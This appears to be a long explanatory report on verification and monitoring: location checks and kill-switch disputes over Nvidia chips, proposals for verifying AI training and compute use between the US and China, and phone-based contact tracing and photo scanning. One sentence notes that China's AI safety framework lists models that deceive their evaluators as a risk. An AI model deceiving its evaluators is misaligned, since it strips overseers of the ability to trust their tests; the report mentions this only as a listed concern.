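In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system.

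Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that these features would give hackers a way in and that no secret backdoor is a good one. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who stole control of it might be able to stop thousands of data centres at once. A government that held it legitimately could also use it to threaten its allies.

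The argument is much weaker against a location check that customers know about and that cannot change anything on the chip. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia could not switch off its chips even if its monitoring service showed that they were in China. Supporters of location checks add that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, so a rough location would be a small addition. Scher and Thiergart write that, unlike an inspection, a remote check can reveal a chip's general location without letting anyone into the building.

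China still has some reason to worry that stricter controls may follow. According to ynet, CSET found in September 2026 that signal checks were the most effective and economical method, but that they reveal smuggling only after it happens and cannot disable the chip. Foster therefore plans to introduce a stricter bill in early 2027 that would require a chip to have a valid licence before it will run. Because a smuggled chip keeps working under location checks, owners find the checks easier to accept, but people who want to stop smuggling find them inadequate.

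### Keys, code and updates

Whether a location check could become a means of control depends partly on who holds the keys. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia provides the certificates that identify a chip, runs the server that determines whether it passes, and signs the report. A Chinese data centre would have to trust an American company that the US government can pressure. A fairer arrangement between rivals would let each side run its own timing servers and check the signatures itself. With a licence lock, whoever held the licensing key could decide which data centres could operate, so that key would need much stronger protection. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

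Another is whether outsiders can read the code. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can see what it collects and where it sends the data. They cannot tell from this code what the chip's built-in software does or how Nvidia uses the data it receives. Baker and colleagues also call for open and thoroughly vetted designs for the chip's security hardware.

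The last question is whether an update can expand what the tool does. *Fleet Intelligence*, Nvidia's release notes for the service, shows how quickly this can happen. Successive versions let cloud companies set up their own alerts about their tenants' machines, added signed reports for auditors, and made all the service's data available to other software. Each change has an ordinary commercial use, and none allows remote shutdown. But a customer who must run the tool to keep receiving chips cannot easily refuse the next version. For now, an operator can disconnect a server from the service with a single command, which protects honest customers from unwelcome changes but also lets smugglers easily avoid monitoring.

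## Checking what AI data centres compute

Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a set of AI chips has performed. A government can't learn this from the chips' location alone, because the same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and an inspector standing next to them would notice little difference. It is difficult to expose a forbidden project without giving a rival the code, the data or the model.

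*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) offers a demanding test case. The United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a certain number of operations unless it is declared in advance and monitored. Companies with large clusters keep records that would show any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat compares the records with lists of chips, and asks for managed access if something looks wrong. The agreement is meant to give each side warning of what the other is doing, and does not limit the size of runs.

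Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. Either agreement requires a way to measure training.

### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes

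$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risks, and this presumption would apply to the model from this run. The run would have fallen below the reporting threshold for companies of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked.

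The same run could take 100,000 chips nine days, or 1,000 chips two and a half years. Either way, it uses 900,000 chip-days. A country with a million such chips has 365 million chip-days a year, so the run would use a quarter of one percent of its annual capacity. A 1 percent error in the country's records could conceal four such runs.

### Shavit's snapshots

Many later proposals build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, published in 2023. It relies on the fact that training gradually changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In outline, it has five steps:

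1. Every so often, each chip stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a hash, like those used to screen DNA orders, so it does not reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a training run in its records.
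5. Inspectors re-run a few segments of the record. They start from one saved copy of the weights, apply the declared code and data, and check that they arrive at the next copy.

The last step makes it hard to invent a harmless-looking training history, because the invented code and data would have to produce the recorded weights. It also takes fairly little computation. If inspectors divided a run into 1,000 segments and repeated ten, they would use 1 percent of the original amount.

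Inspectors can sample the chips, as they would to test a registry. If a share *s* of a country's chips took part in a secret run, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

If 1 percent of a country's chips took part in the run, inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. The 10,000 chips in the example would be 1 percent of the total in a country with a million chips. In a country with ten million, they would be only 0.1 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

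The visits also have to be frequent. As Daley points out, finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model gives no warning. A single annual inspection could easily come months after a 90-day run had finished.

The fingerprints reveal very little, but re-running a segment requires the actual code, data and weights, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order". Chips also round slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error that a cheat may be able to exploit. The scheme also relies on owners being unable to stop their chips from storing fingerprints or to alter the fingerprints afterwards, which is a strong assumption when the owner may be a government.

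### Six layers

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, write that inspectors have to confirm both that declared work is what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. If fully developed, each could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them.

| Layer | How it works | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
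|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Potentially everything a chip does | Some versions are in commercial use, but they are not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Parts of the model and training data, unless the device filters them out | Inspectors could add some versions to existing chips, but both the devices and the analysis need more research |
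| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of the declared work | When a data centre is busy, and the details of any work re-run | Inspectors could add sensors to existing data centres, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report specific kinds of violation in confidence | What the employee knows and chooses to report | Nearly ready |
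| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Trade secrets, if the questions stray | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, intercepted messages and other means | Whatever the agency can obtain | In use already |

The human layers are available soonest because they need no new technology. Defectors exposed much of the Iraqi and Soviet biological weapons programmes, so there is some reason to expect insiders would also report a secret AI project. But a project that needs only a few dozen loyal engineers is much easier to hide than one with tens of thousands of employees. Baker and colleagues say better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable but could also be abused. A government could, for example, also make engineers take lie-detector tests about their politics.

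Inspectors use the sensors to estimate how much computation a data centre performed, then subtract the work they have checked. Any remainder might be a violation. This method resembles the material balance that inspectors used in Iraq. Power use gives only a rough estimate because different programs draw different amounts of power for the same number of operations. A 5 percent error in the estimate for a million chips could leave 50,000 chips' worth of work unexplained.

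Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until there is substantial progress. The main problems include how to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, how to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and how to recognise code and data written to get past a partial re-run.

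### Tamper-resistant hardware

Scher and Thiergart give particular attention to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips may exchange data with it. In one design, the enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

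FlexHEG might reveal less than any method that sends inspectors raw records, because they could receive only the result of the processor's check. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Engineers were still describing pilots of related equipment in the second half of 2026, so that estimate looks optimistic, at least without the funding a treaty might bring.

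A processor that can cut a chip off from its neighbours can also enforce rules, which raises the worry about kill switches again. Even in normal operation, an owner would worry that the enclosure might destroy a $40,000 chip by mistake.

A simpler mechanism limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is enough for the group to receive questions and send answers as text, but not to join a large training run efficiently, because groups in such a run have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

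Suppose the group produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, which is 400 kilobytes a second. An update to a model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 800 gigabytes. At 400 kilobytes a second, sending one update through the connection would take about 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates.

Inspectors using this method need physical access but not access to code, and Scher and Thiergart think it requires only minor changes to existing technology. Developers have been learning to train models with less communication between chips, and the method will become less effective if that continues. It also would not prevent improvements that require no large training run. For example, some models become more capable when given more computation for each problem, which a group of chips with a slow connection can supply.

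Agreements might also limit how capable or dangerous a model may be. To check compliance, Scher and Thiergart describe running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing it or revealing their tests to its owner. Nvidia sells chips with this feature, though they may not be secure enough against a state. Even with perfect security, the tests may fail to measure the properties that matter, because researchers are still learning how to evaluate models.

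### Prototypes in 2026

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, groups the methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Interviews and audits seem to belong to the first, re-runs and cryptographic proofs to the second, and taps and sensors to the third. They are complementary because a proof can establish that a particular model produced a reply but gives no information about the chips in the next building. A power meter can show that those chips are running, though not what they are computing.

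The most advanced published proof system is FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released with academic and industry partners in November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it produces a zero-knowledge proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token.

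The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the model's weights, so that it cannot secretly swap them later. It can then prove that individual replies came from those weights. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 20 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times the normal computation per chip.

That overhead would make proving every reply impractical, but a checker could ask for proofs of a few replies chosen at random. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the provider's computing costs. If the provider had used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching it, as with Shavit's chips.

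The team used software to check the mathematical argument that a false proof will fail. But Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code all agree. FlashProve covers only inference, meaning the use of a finished model. It cannot show how the model was trained, or that the provider is using no other chips.

Other teams are building equipment to monitor the chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment. The red team controls the test plan and publishes even negative findings, so the testbed provides better evidence than a developer's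 demonstration.

A participant in the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* explains that taps could work without recording everything if the inspector sampled one network link at a time and the operator could not predict which link or when. The participant recommends checking inference first and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Interest in the field has grown, and in May more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

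These tools are not ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on for permitted work. If this is right, the lack of workload verification would make a strict agreement more expensive but not impossible. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that giving inspectors more access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

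### Compute accounting for companies

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a less ambitious system in which AI companies regularly report how they divide their computation between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors verify the reports. These reports would support "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI systems.

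Lifland argues that restricting only large training runs would leave a gap, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms through smaller experiments. Progress might then jump when someone approved the next large run. Daley's test case has the same gap, since it doesn't require anyone to declare smaller experiments.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure in four steps:

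1. The company logs every job its chips perform. An entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible, along with details such as the code and data.
2. Staff and AI systems classify each job according to whether it helps make AI more capable. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
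3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In an illustrative disclosure, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent after pacing, and serving customers takes up 51 percent. The blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

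Dean and Larsen argue that the basic procedure would fail if a company were under strong pressure to cheat, but that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That figure is an estimate for a proposed system with those measures in place. It assumes that auditors can deal with the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most, which are computation done outside the company and capabilities work classified as something else. Either could happen without anyone explicitly lying.

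If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities might actually be using 21 percent. That would still be far below 66 percent, so the cap would slow the company down. But in a company with a million chips, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for six of the 10,000-chip training runs at once. So the audit would be much better at checking a company's overall priorities than at finding one secret run.

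Capabilities work is also hard to distinguish from other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and for customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave capabilities work uncounted. This makes cheating harder, but it could discourage safety research that also improves a model.

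The public totals reveal fairly little, but the log behind them is very sensitive. It links jobs to named employees and to customers' access keys, and it includes customers' conversations unless the company has agreed not to keep them. An auditor who could search the log freely would learn the company's research plans, and a government that obtained it could look up individual users. The auditor could instead work on the company's premises and take away only the results, much as inspectors do under managed access.

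In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the American government to speed up work on verification technology, but they oppose creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Compute accounting could concentrate power in this way if the rules favoured the companies that already had the most chips and the largest compliance departments.

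### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

American AI companies have already promised some outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

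Dean and Larsen give their auditor the much more specific job of checking what the chip-hours were used for. An auditor who examines internal controls might confirm that a company has a procedure for approving large training runs without finding out whether every run went through it. The Accord's auditors could do compute accounting too, but only if the companies agreed. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in a company's published safety framework under California law, and later in financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries a real penalty.

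Independent evaluators working inside AI companies would see more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this arrangement in September. His company committed to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, an interview with the technology analyst Poe Zhao, the evaluators would have the same access as employees while a model was in development. They could test whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds.

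An evaluator of this kind might notice things that no log records, such as a team that has stopped discussing its work. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access, and perhaps for pay, may hesitate to report bad news. The evaluator also learns a great deal, so the company and the public need to know who else receives the information. UNSCOM had similar problems with its borrowed inspectors.

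Neither arrangement would do much to reassure China, which would have no reason to trust an American evaluator in an American company. China has no equivalent arrangement. The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but current rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role during development. China's latest AI safety framework lists risks such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance.

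### Filterability

The main objection to relying on new technology, made in Vaynman's article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), is that new monitoring tools can make states less willing to accept arms control if they also improve espionage.

Daley gives examples of what AI could infer from harmless-looking reports. A series of summaries may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing base is. The reports could also reveal when a new model is due if they are combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers.

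He thinks this could lead to a vicious circle. A country worried about spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make the first country more worried about spying. Something similar happened in the debate over banning nuclear tests. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, and opponents of a ban treated this as proof that no ban could be verified. Supporters replied that muffling a test would be very difficult and that getting caught would be disastrous.

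Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected country can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He wants technical experts to test how much information the system leaks when someone queries it many times or combines the results with other data. Filterability resembles Trask and colleagues' output privacy, but it also lets the inspected country audit the inspectors.

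The objection is much stronger against raw data than against filtered answers. A secretariat that received hourly activity figures from 50 data centres would get 438,000 numbers a year, enough to reconstruct much of a country's research schedule. If it instead received one yes or no each month for the whole country, it would get 12 answers a year, and a string of yeses would reveal little except that the country was complying.

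Filtering, however, requires a system that turns the raw data into a yes or no, and both countries have to trust it, as they would have to trust the information barrier in a warhead inspection. A "no" could also result from a faulty sensor, and the secretariat would then have to ask for closer access just when the inspected country was most suspicious. Filtering also cannot hide the declarations themselves, from which each side would learn when the other was starting a large training run, but sharing that information is the purpose of the agreement.

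Daley accepts that filterability is unproven against a hostile state. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but this falls far short of protecting a national system. No filter can control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

He also recommends that experts from both countries test the equipment together before negotiators commit themselves, using agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat. The Group of Scientific Experts provides a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted some of these methods. This is some evidence against the vicious circle, since better monitoring eventually helped negotiators agree on a ban, although the treaty has never entered into force. But today's AI thresholds may become obsolete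 in less than two decades. If better algorithms halved every year the computation a given model required, developers could match a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations with a tenth as many after a little over three years.

### Would the two governments agree?

Both sides must also want an agreement. Daley points out that warning is worth most to a country that is behind. If a country expects its lead to give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to announce its next training run. Both countries may be more interested in an agreement when neither is sure of staying ahead.

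The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, doubts that the comparison with nuclear weapons fits at all. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and the rivalry is a contest over chips, energy, factories and talent, so a treaty that counts and caps weapons would be the wrong instrument. This is a good argument against trying to limit AI as a whole. It is weaker against an agreement to declare large training runs, because these need thousands of scarce chips in known places. However, even those chips may be doing civilian, commercial and military work at once.

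Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. He also notes that China seems to prefer catching up in nuclear weapons to negotiating limits while it is behind. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has voiced the suspicion that safety talks are a covert way to contain the country, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). American chip controls make this suspicion easier to believe, because the United States could use the lists of chips needed for a verification agreement to enforce those controls.

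Kimmel also gives examples of agreements between the United States and China that failed when needed. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but neither trusted the other to judge what counted as a violation. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary tried to call on a crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

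The official talks are much more modest than Daley's test case. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 September 2026 that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models, which China denied.

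The Korea Times argues against any package deal and would settle for each side learning what the other fears and how it is responding. A notification system could help with that without letting anyone into a data centre, but each government would still decide which incidents to report.

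## Phone monitoring: contact tracing and photo scanning

Most adults carry a phone with a camera, a microphone and several radios, so a government or company can monitor them by adding software. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments released apps that recorded which phones had been near each other, so that people could find out if they had been exposed. In 2021 Apple planned to check its customers' photos against a list of known child-abuse images, and the European Union has been negotiating since 2022 over similar checks on private messages. These systems monitor ordinary people, who cannot negotiate the terms as a government or an AI company can. They have to rely on the system's design, the law, or the promises of whoever runs it.

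### Contact tracing without a central list

Contact tracing means finding people who have been near an infectious person, so that they can get tested or stay at home before they infect anyone else. Tracers normally interview the patient, but a patient can't name a stranger who sat nearby on a train. Phones can help because they detect each other by Bluetooth, a short-range radio.

The obvious method would be for every phone to report its encounters to a central database, but the database would also show who had met a journalist or attended a protest. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, proposed a design called DP-3T that needs no such database. Its simplest version has five steps:

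1. Each phone creates a random secret number, the seed, and turns it into a new seed every day.
2. From the day's seed, the phone calculates a set of random-looking codes and broadcasts each one for a few minutes. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it uses 96 a day, and nobody who overhears two of them can tell that they came from the same phone.
3. Phones nearby store the codes they receive, along with the date and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
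4. If the owner tests positive, a health authority authorises the phone to upload its seed from the first day the owner was infectious. The phone then starts again with a new random seed.
5. Every phone regularly downloads the uploaded seeds, recalculates the codes and looks for them in its own records. If the encounters were close and long enough, it warns its owner.

The phone calculates the seed for day *t* from the previous day's seed with a hash function *H*:

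$$SK_t = H(SK_{t-1})$$

Anyone can run *H* forwards, but nobody can run it backwards, so Tuesday's seed reveals the codes for Tuesday and later days but not for Monday. The server only passes on seeds from people who have tested positive. It never receives information about whom they met, so nobody can force its operator to hand that information over.

Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phones in 2020, with an independent seed for each day. Troncoso and colleagues recommended a new seed every two or four hours, because uploading one slightly exposes its owner. Once a seed is public, anyone can tell which codes belong together, so someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town centre could follow an infected person from one receiver to the next. Seeds that cover shorter periods reduce this risk and let patients omit particular times from the upload, such as a Monday morning,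 but they require larger downloads. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a review of several designs, argues that DP-3T protects the people who receive warnings better than the infected people who trigger them.

### TraceTogether

Singapore released its own app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020), a paper by the app's developers at the government's technology agency, describes a system that also stores encounters on the phone but leaves the matching to officials. Users registered a phone number, and a government server sent their phones short-lived codes. Each code was the user's identity, encrypted so that only the health authority could decrypt it.

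A patient who tested positive uploaded the codes their phone had *received*, and the authority decrypted them to find out whom the patient had met. In DP-3T, a patient uploads only the data needed to recreate the codes their phone has *sent*.

| | DP-3T and Apple-Google | TraceTogether |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | Each phone | A government server |
| What a patient uploads | Seeds for the patient's own codes | Codes from other people's phones |
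| Who looks for matches | Each phone | The health authority |
| Who learns that someone was exposed | That person | The health authority, which contacts them |

Bay and colleagues had good reasons to involve officials. A human tracer can consider that a short meeting in a stuffy room may be riskier than a longer one outdoors. Tracers can also start tracing the contacts of a patient's close relatives before the relatives test positive, and explain the news to someone who is frightened. Bay and colleagues accepted that countries with less trust in their health institutions might prefer a fully decentralised system.

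### Police access in Singapore

Singapore's original privacy policy limited TraceTogether data to contact tracing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Singapore's police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021), and several ministers gave the same assurance. But on 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021).

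The next day, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, admitted in his *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he had not thought of the criminal procedure law when he gave his earlier assurances. He also pointed out that the app did not track location, that it encrypted its records and deleted them after 25 days, and that the police could get the data only by requiring someone to produce their phone or token (a small device for people without the app). But encryption did not protect users from the government, which held the key and could turn the codes into names. Police who seized a DP-3T phone would find only random codes, unless they also had the phone of the person they suspected its owner had met.

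A speaker for the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why the government had taken months to correct the assurances. In the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error and promised to restrict police use by law. Under the *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021), which Parliament took up in February, police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killing, kidnapping and serious sexual assault. Officials who misused it faced a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both. These limits overrode other laws, and only Parliament could add to the list of offences.

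The Workers' Party supported the bill but found some of the categories vague. Its speaker asked who would decide whether a case qualified, and thought the investigator should not decide alone. She also doubted that the data would help much, because people could turn Bluetooth off or leave their tokens at home.

The law required officials to delete the data once they no longer needed the system, and they apparently did. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, says that by 1 February 2024 officials had deleted everything except records from one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

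As in Singapore, authorities in Western Australia obtained contact tracing data. They did so twice, from the state's SafeWA check-in app, and lawmakers hurried through stronger protections in June 2021, according to *WA Police murder investigation using QR contact tracing data prompts law reform* (Coade, 2021).

It is hard to tell how much the disclosure reduced trust. Balakrishnan put participation at 78 percent in early January, and by 1 February it was above 80 percent, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). But the government was making participation a condition of entering public places, so people had other reasons to join.

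Uploading data after a positive test remained voluntary, so upload rates are a better measure of willingness. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) found that 93 percent of patients between August 2021 and February 2022 had a registered device, but only 52 percent of those uploaded their data, so officials received data from just under half of all patients. Distrust may have contributed to the low upload rate, but so may fatigue, and officials had by then stopped phoning most patients to encourage them to upload.

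### Lives saved in England and Wales

England and Wales tested a centralised app on the Isle of Wight in 2020, then switched to the Apple-Google system and released the NHS COVID-19 app on 24 September. By December it had about 13.5 million active users, or 29 percent of people aged 16 and over (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*). The number peaked at 18 million in July 2021, after the government required visitors to some venues to register, which the app made convenient. Between 71 and 88 percent of users kept contact tracing switched on.

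In 2021, Chris Wymant and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of the app's first three months. According to Kendall and colleagues, the study estimated that the app had reduced cases by 13 percent (plausible range 5 to 19), based on a model of how warnings changed people's behaviour, or by 24 percent (range 14 to 33), based on a statistical analysis of differences between areas. Areas where many people installed the app may also have been more cautious in other ways, which could have inflated the second figure.

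A change to the app's settings served as an unplanned experiment and makes the results more convincing. After the developers made the change on 29 October 2020, the app sent 2.9 times as many warnings per case, and the estimated effect grew by a similar factor, between 2.4 and 2.8.

Kendall and colleagues extended the model to the whole first year. For each day, they estimated

$$\text{cases averted} = N \times p \times f \times r \times C$$

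where *N* is the number of people warned and *p* is the proportion of them who were infected. The third factor, *f*, is the share of the infectious period between the warning and the moment the person would have found out some other way. The fourth, *r*, is how far the person cut down on risky contacts in that time, and *C* is the number of later cases that would otherwise have followed.

For example, suppose the app warned 10,000 people, of whom 6 percent were infected with half their infectious period remaining. Suppose also that those warned cut risky contacts by 60 percent, and that each infected person would otherwise have led to five more cases. The app would then have averted 900 cases. Kendall and colleagues used a 60 percent reduction in risky contacts for the period before May 2021 but considered anything from 38 to 82 percent plausible. In this example, that range alone would put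 the number of averted cases between 570 and 1,230.

The central estimate is that the app averted one million cases over the year (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), or about one for every seven warnings, and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). These figures call for some caution because some members of the research team worked for the health agency that ran the app. But the model also left out some likely benefits, such as people avoiding crowds so they wouldn't get a warning. Even the low estimate would be a large return for fairly cheap software.

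The same approach may not have a large effect elsewhere. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that the app prevented at most 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021 in the six provinces that used it most.

### What decentralisation cost public-health teams

The English app notified only the exposed person, so officials could not phone that person, offer help or check that they stayed at home. They also could not use the app to find places where the virus was spreading. Troncoso and colleagues had left out that feature, along with data for researchers, because both would have required phones to share much more information.

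Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals. They could not tell how many people warned by the app had already heard from a human tracer, and they had little evidence of how many followed the advice. Someone who entered positive tests on several days might appear in the data as several cases. Much of the uncertainty about the number of lives saved therefore comes from the app's privacy protections.

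Automatic warnings may also have been less precise than human tracing. Chow and colleagues found that 3.6 percent of the people TraceTogether warned automatically later tested positive, compared with 12.5 percent of those quarantined by human tracers who used the same data. The comparison is rough because the two groups met different definitions of a close contact. The automatic warnings were faster, taking 18 hours on average instead of 28, and the English app usually took less than four.

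The English app's protections seem to have held. Apple and Google had to approve what data it collected, and in April 2021 they blocked an update that would have asked infected users to upload a list of venues they had visited. This was a form of flow governance, since the government could not change the system alone. But it also meant that two American companies, over which voters had no say, overruled an elected government on public health.

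Better protection did not clearly make people more willing to share. Kendall and colleagues estimate that 40 to 55 percent of app users who reported a positive test agreed to let the app warn their contacts, close to Singapore's 52 percent. The countries differed in too many ways for this to settle the question. Still, few users will ever read a cryptographic protocol, and many who left the English app in the summer of 2021 probably did so because of the flood of warnings, which newspapers called a "pingdemic".

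### Apple's plan to scan photos

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Other companies already scanned photos on their own servers, but Apple wanted to do part of the work on the phone so that it would learn nothing about customers who had no such images.

The system relied on image fingerprints from Apple's NeuralHash, which used a neural network to summarise what a picture looked like and converted the summary into a 96-bit number. Resized or compressed copies of a known picture would normally have the same number as the original. An ordinary hash would miss these copies because it changes completely if someone alters a single pixel.

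Child-safety organisations would supply fingerprints of known images, and Apple would encrypt the list and store it on every iPhone. When a customer uploaded a photo, the phone would calculate its fingerprint and attach a "safety voucher", an encrypted file containing a small copy of the picture. The encryption would let Apple's server remove the voucher's outer layer only if the fingerprint was on the list. The phone could not read the list or tell whether a photo had matched.

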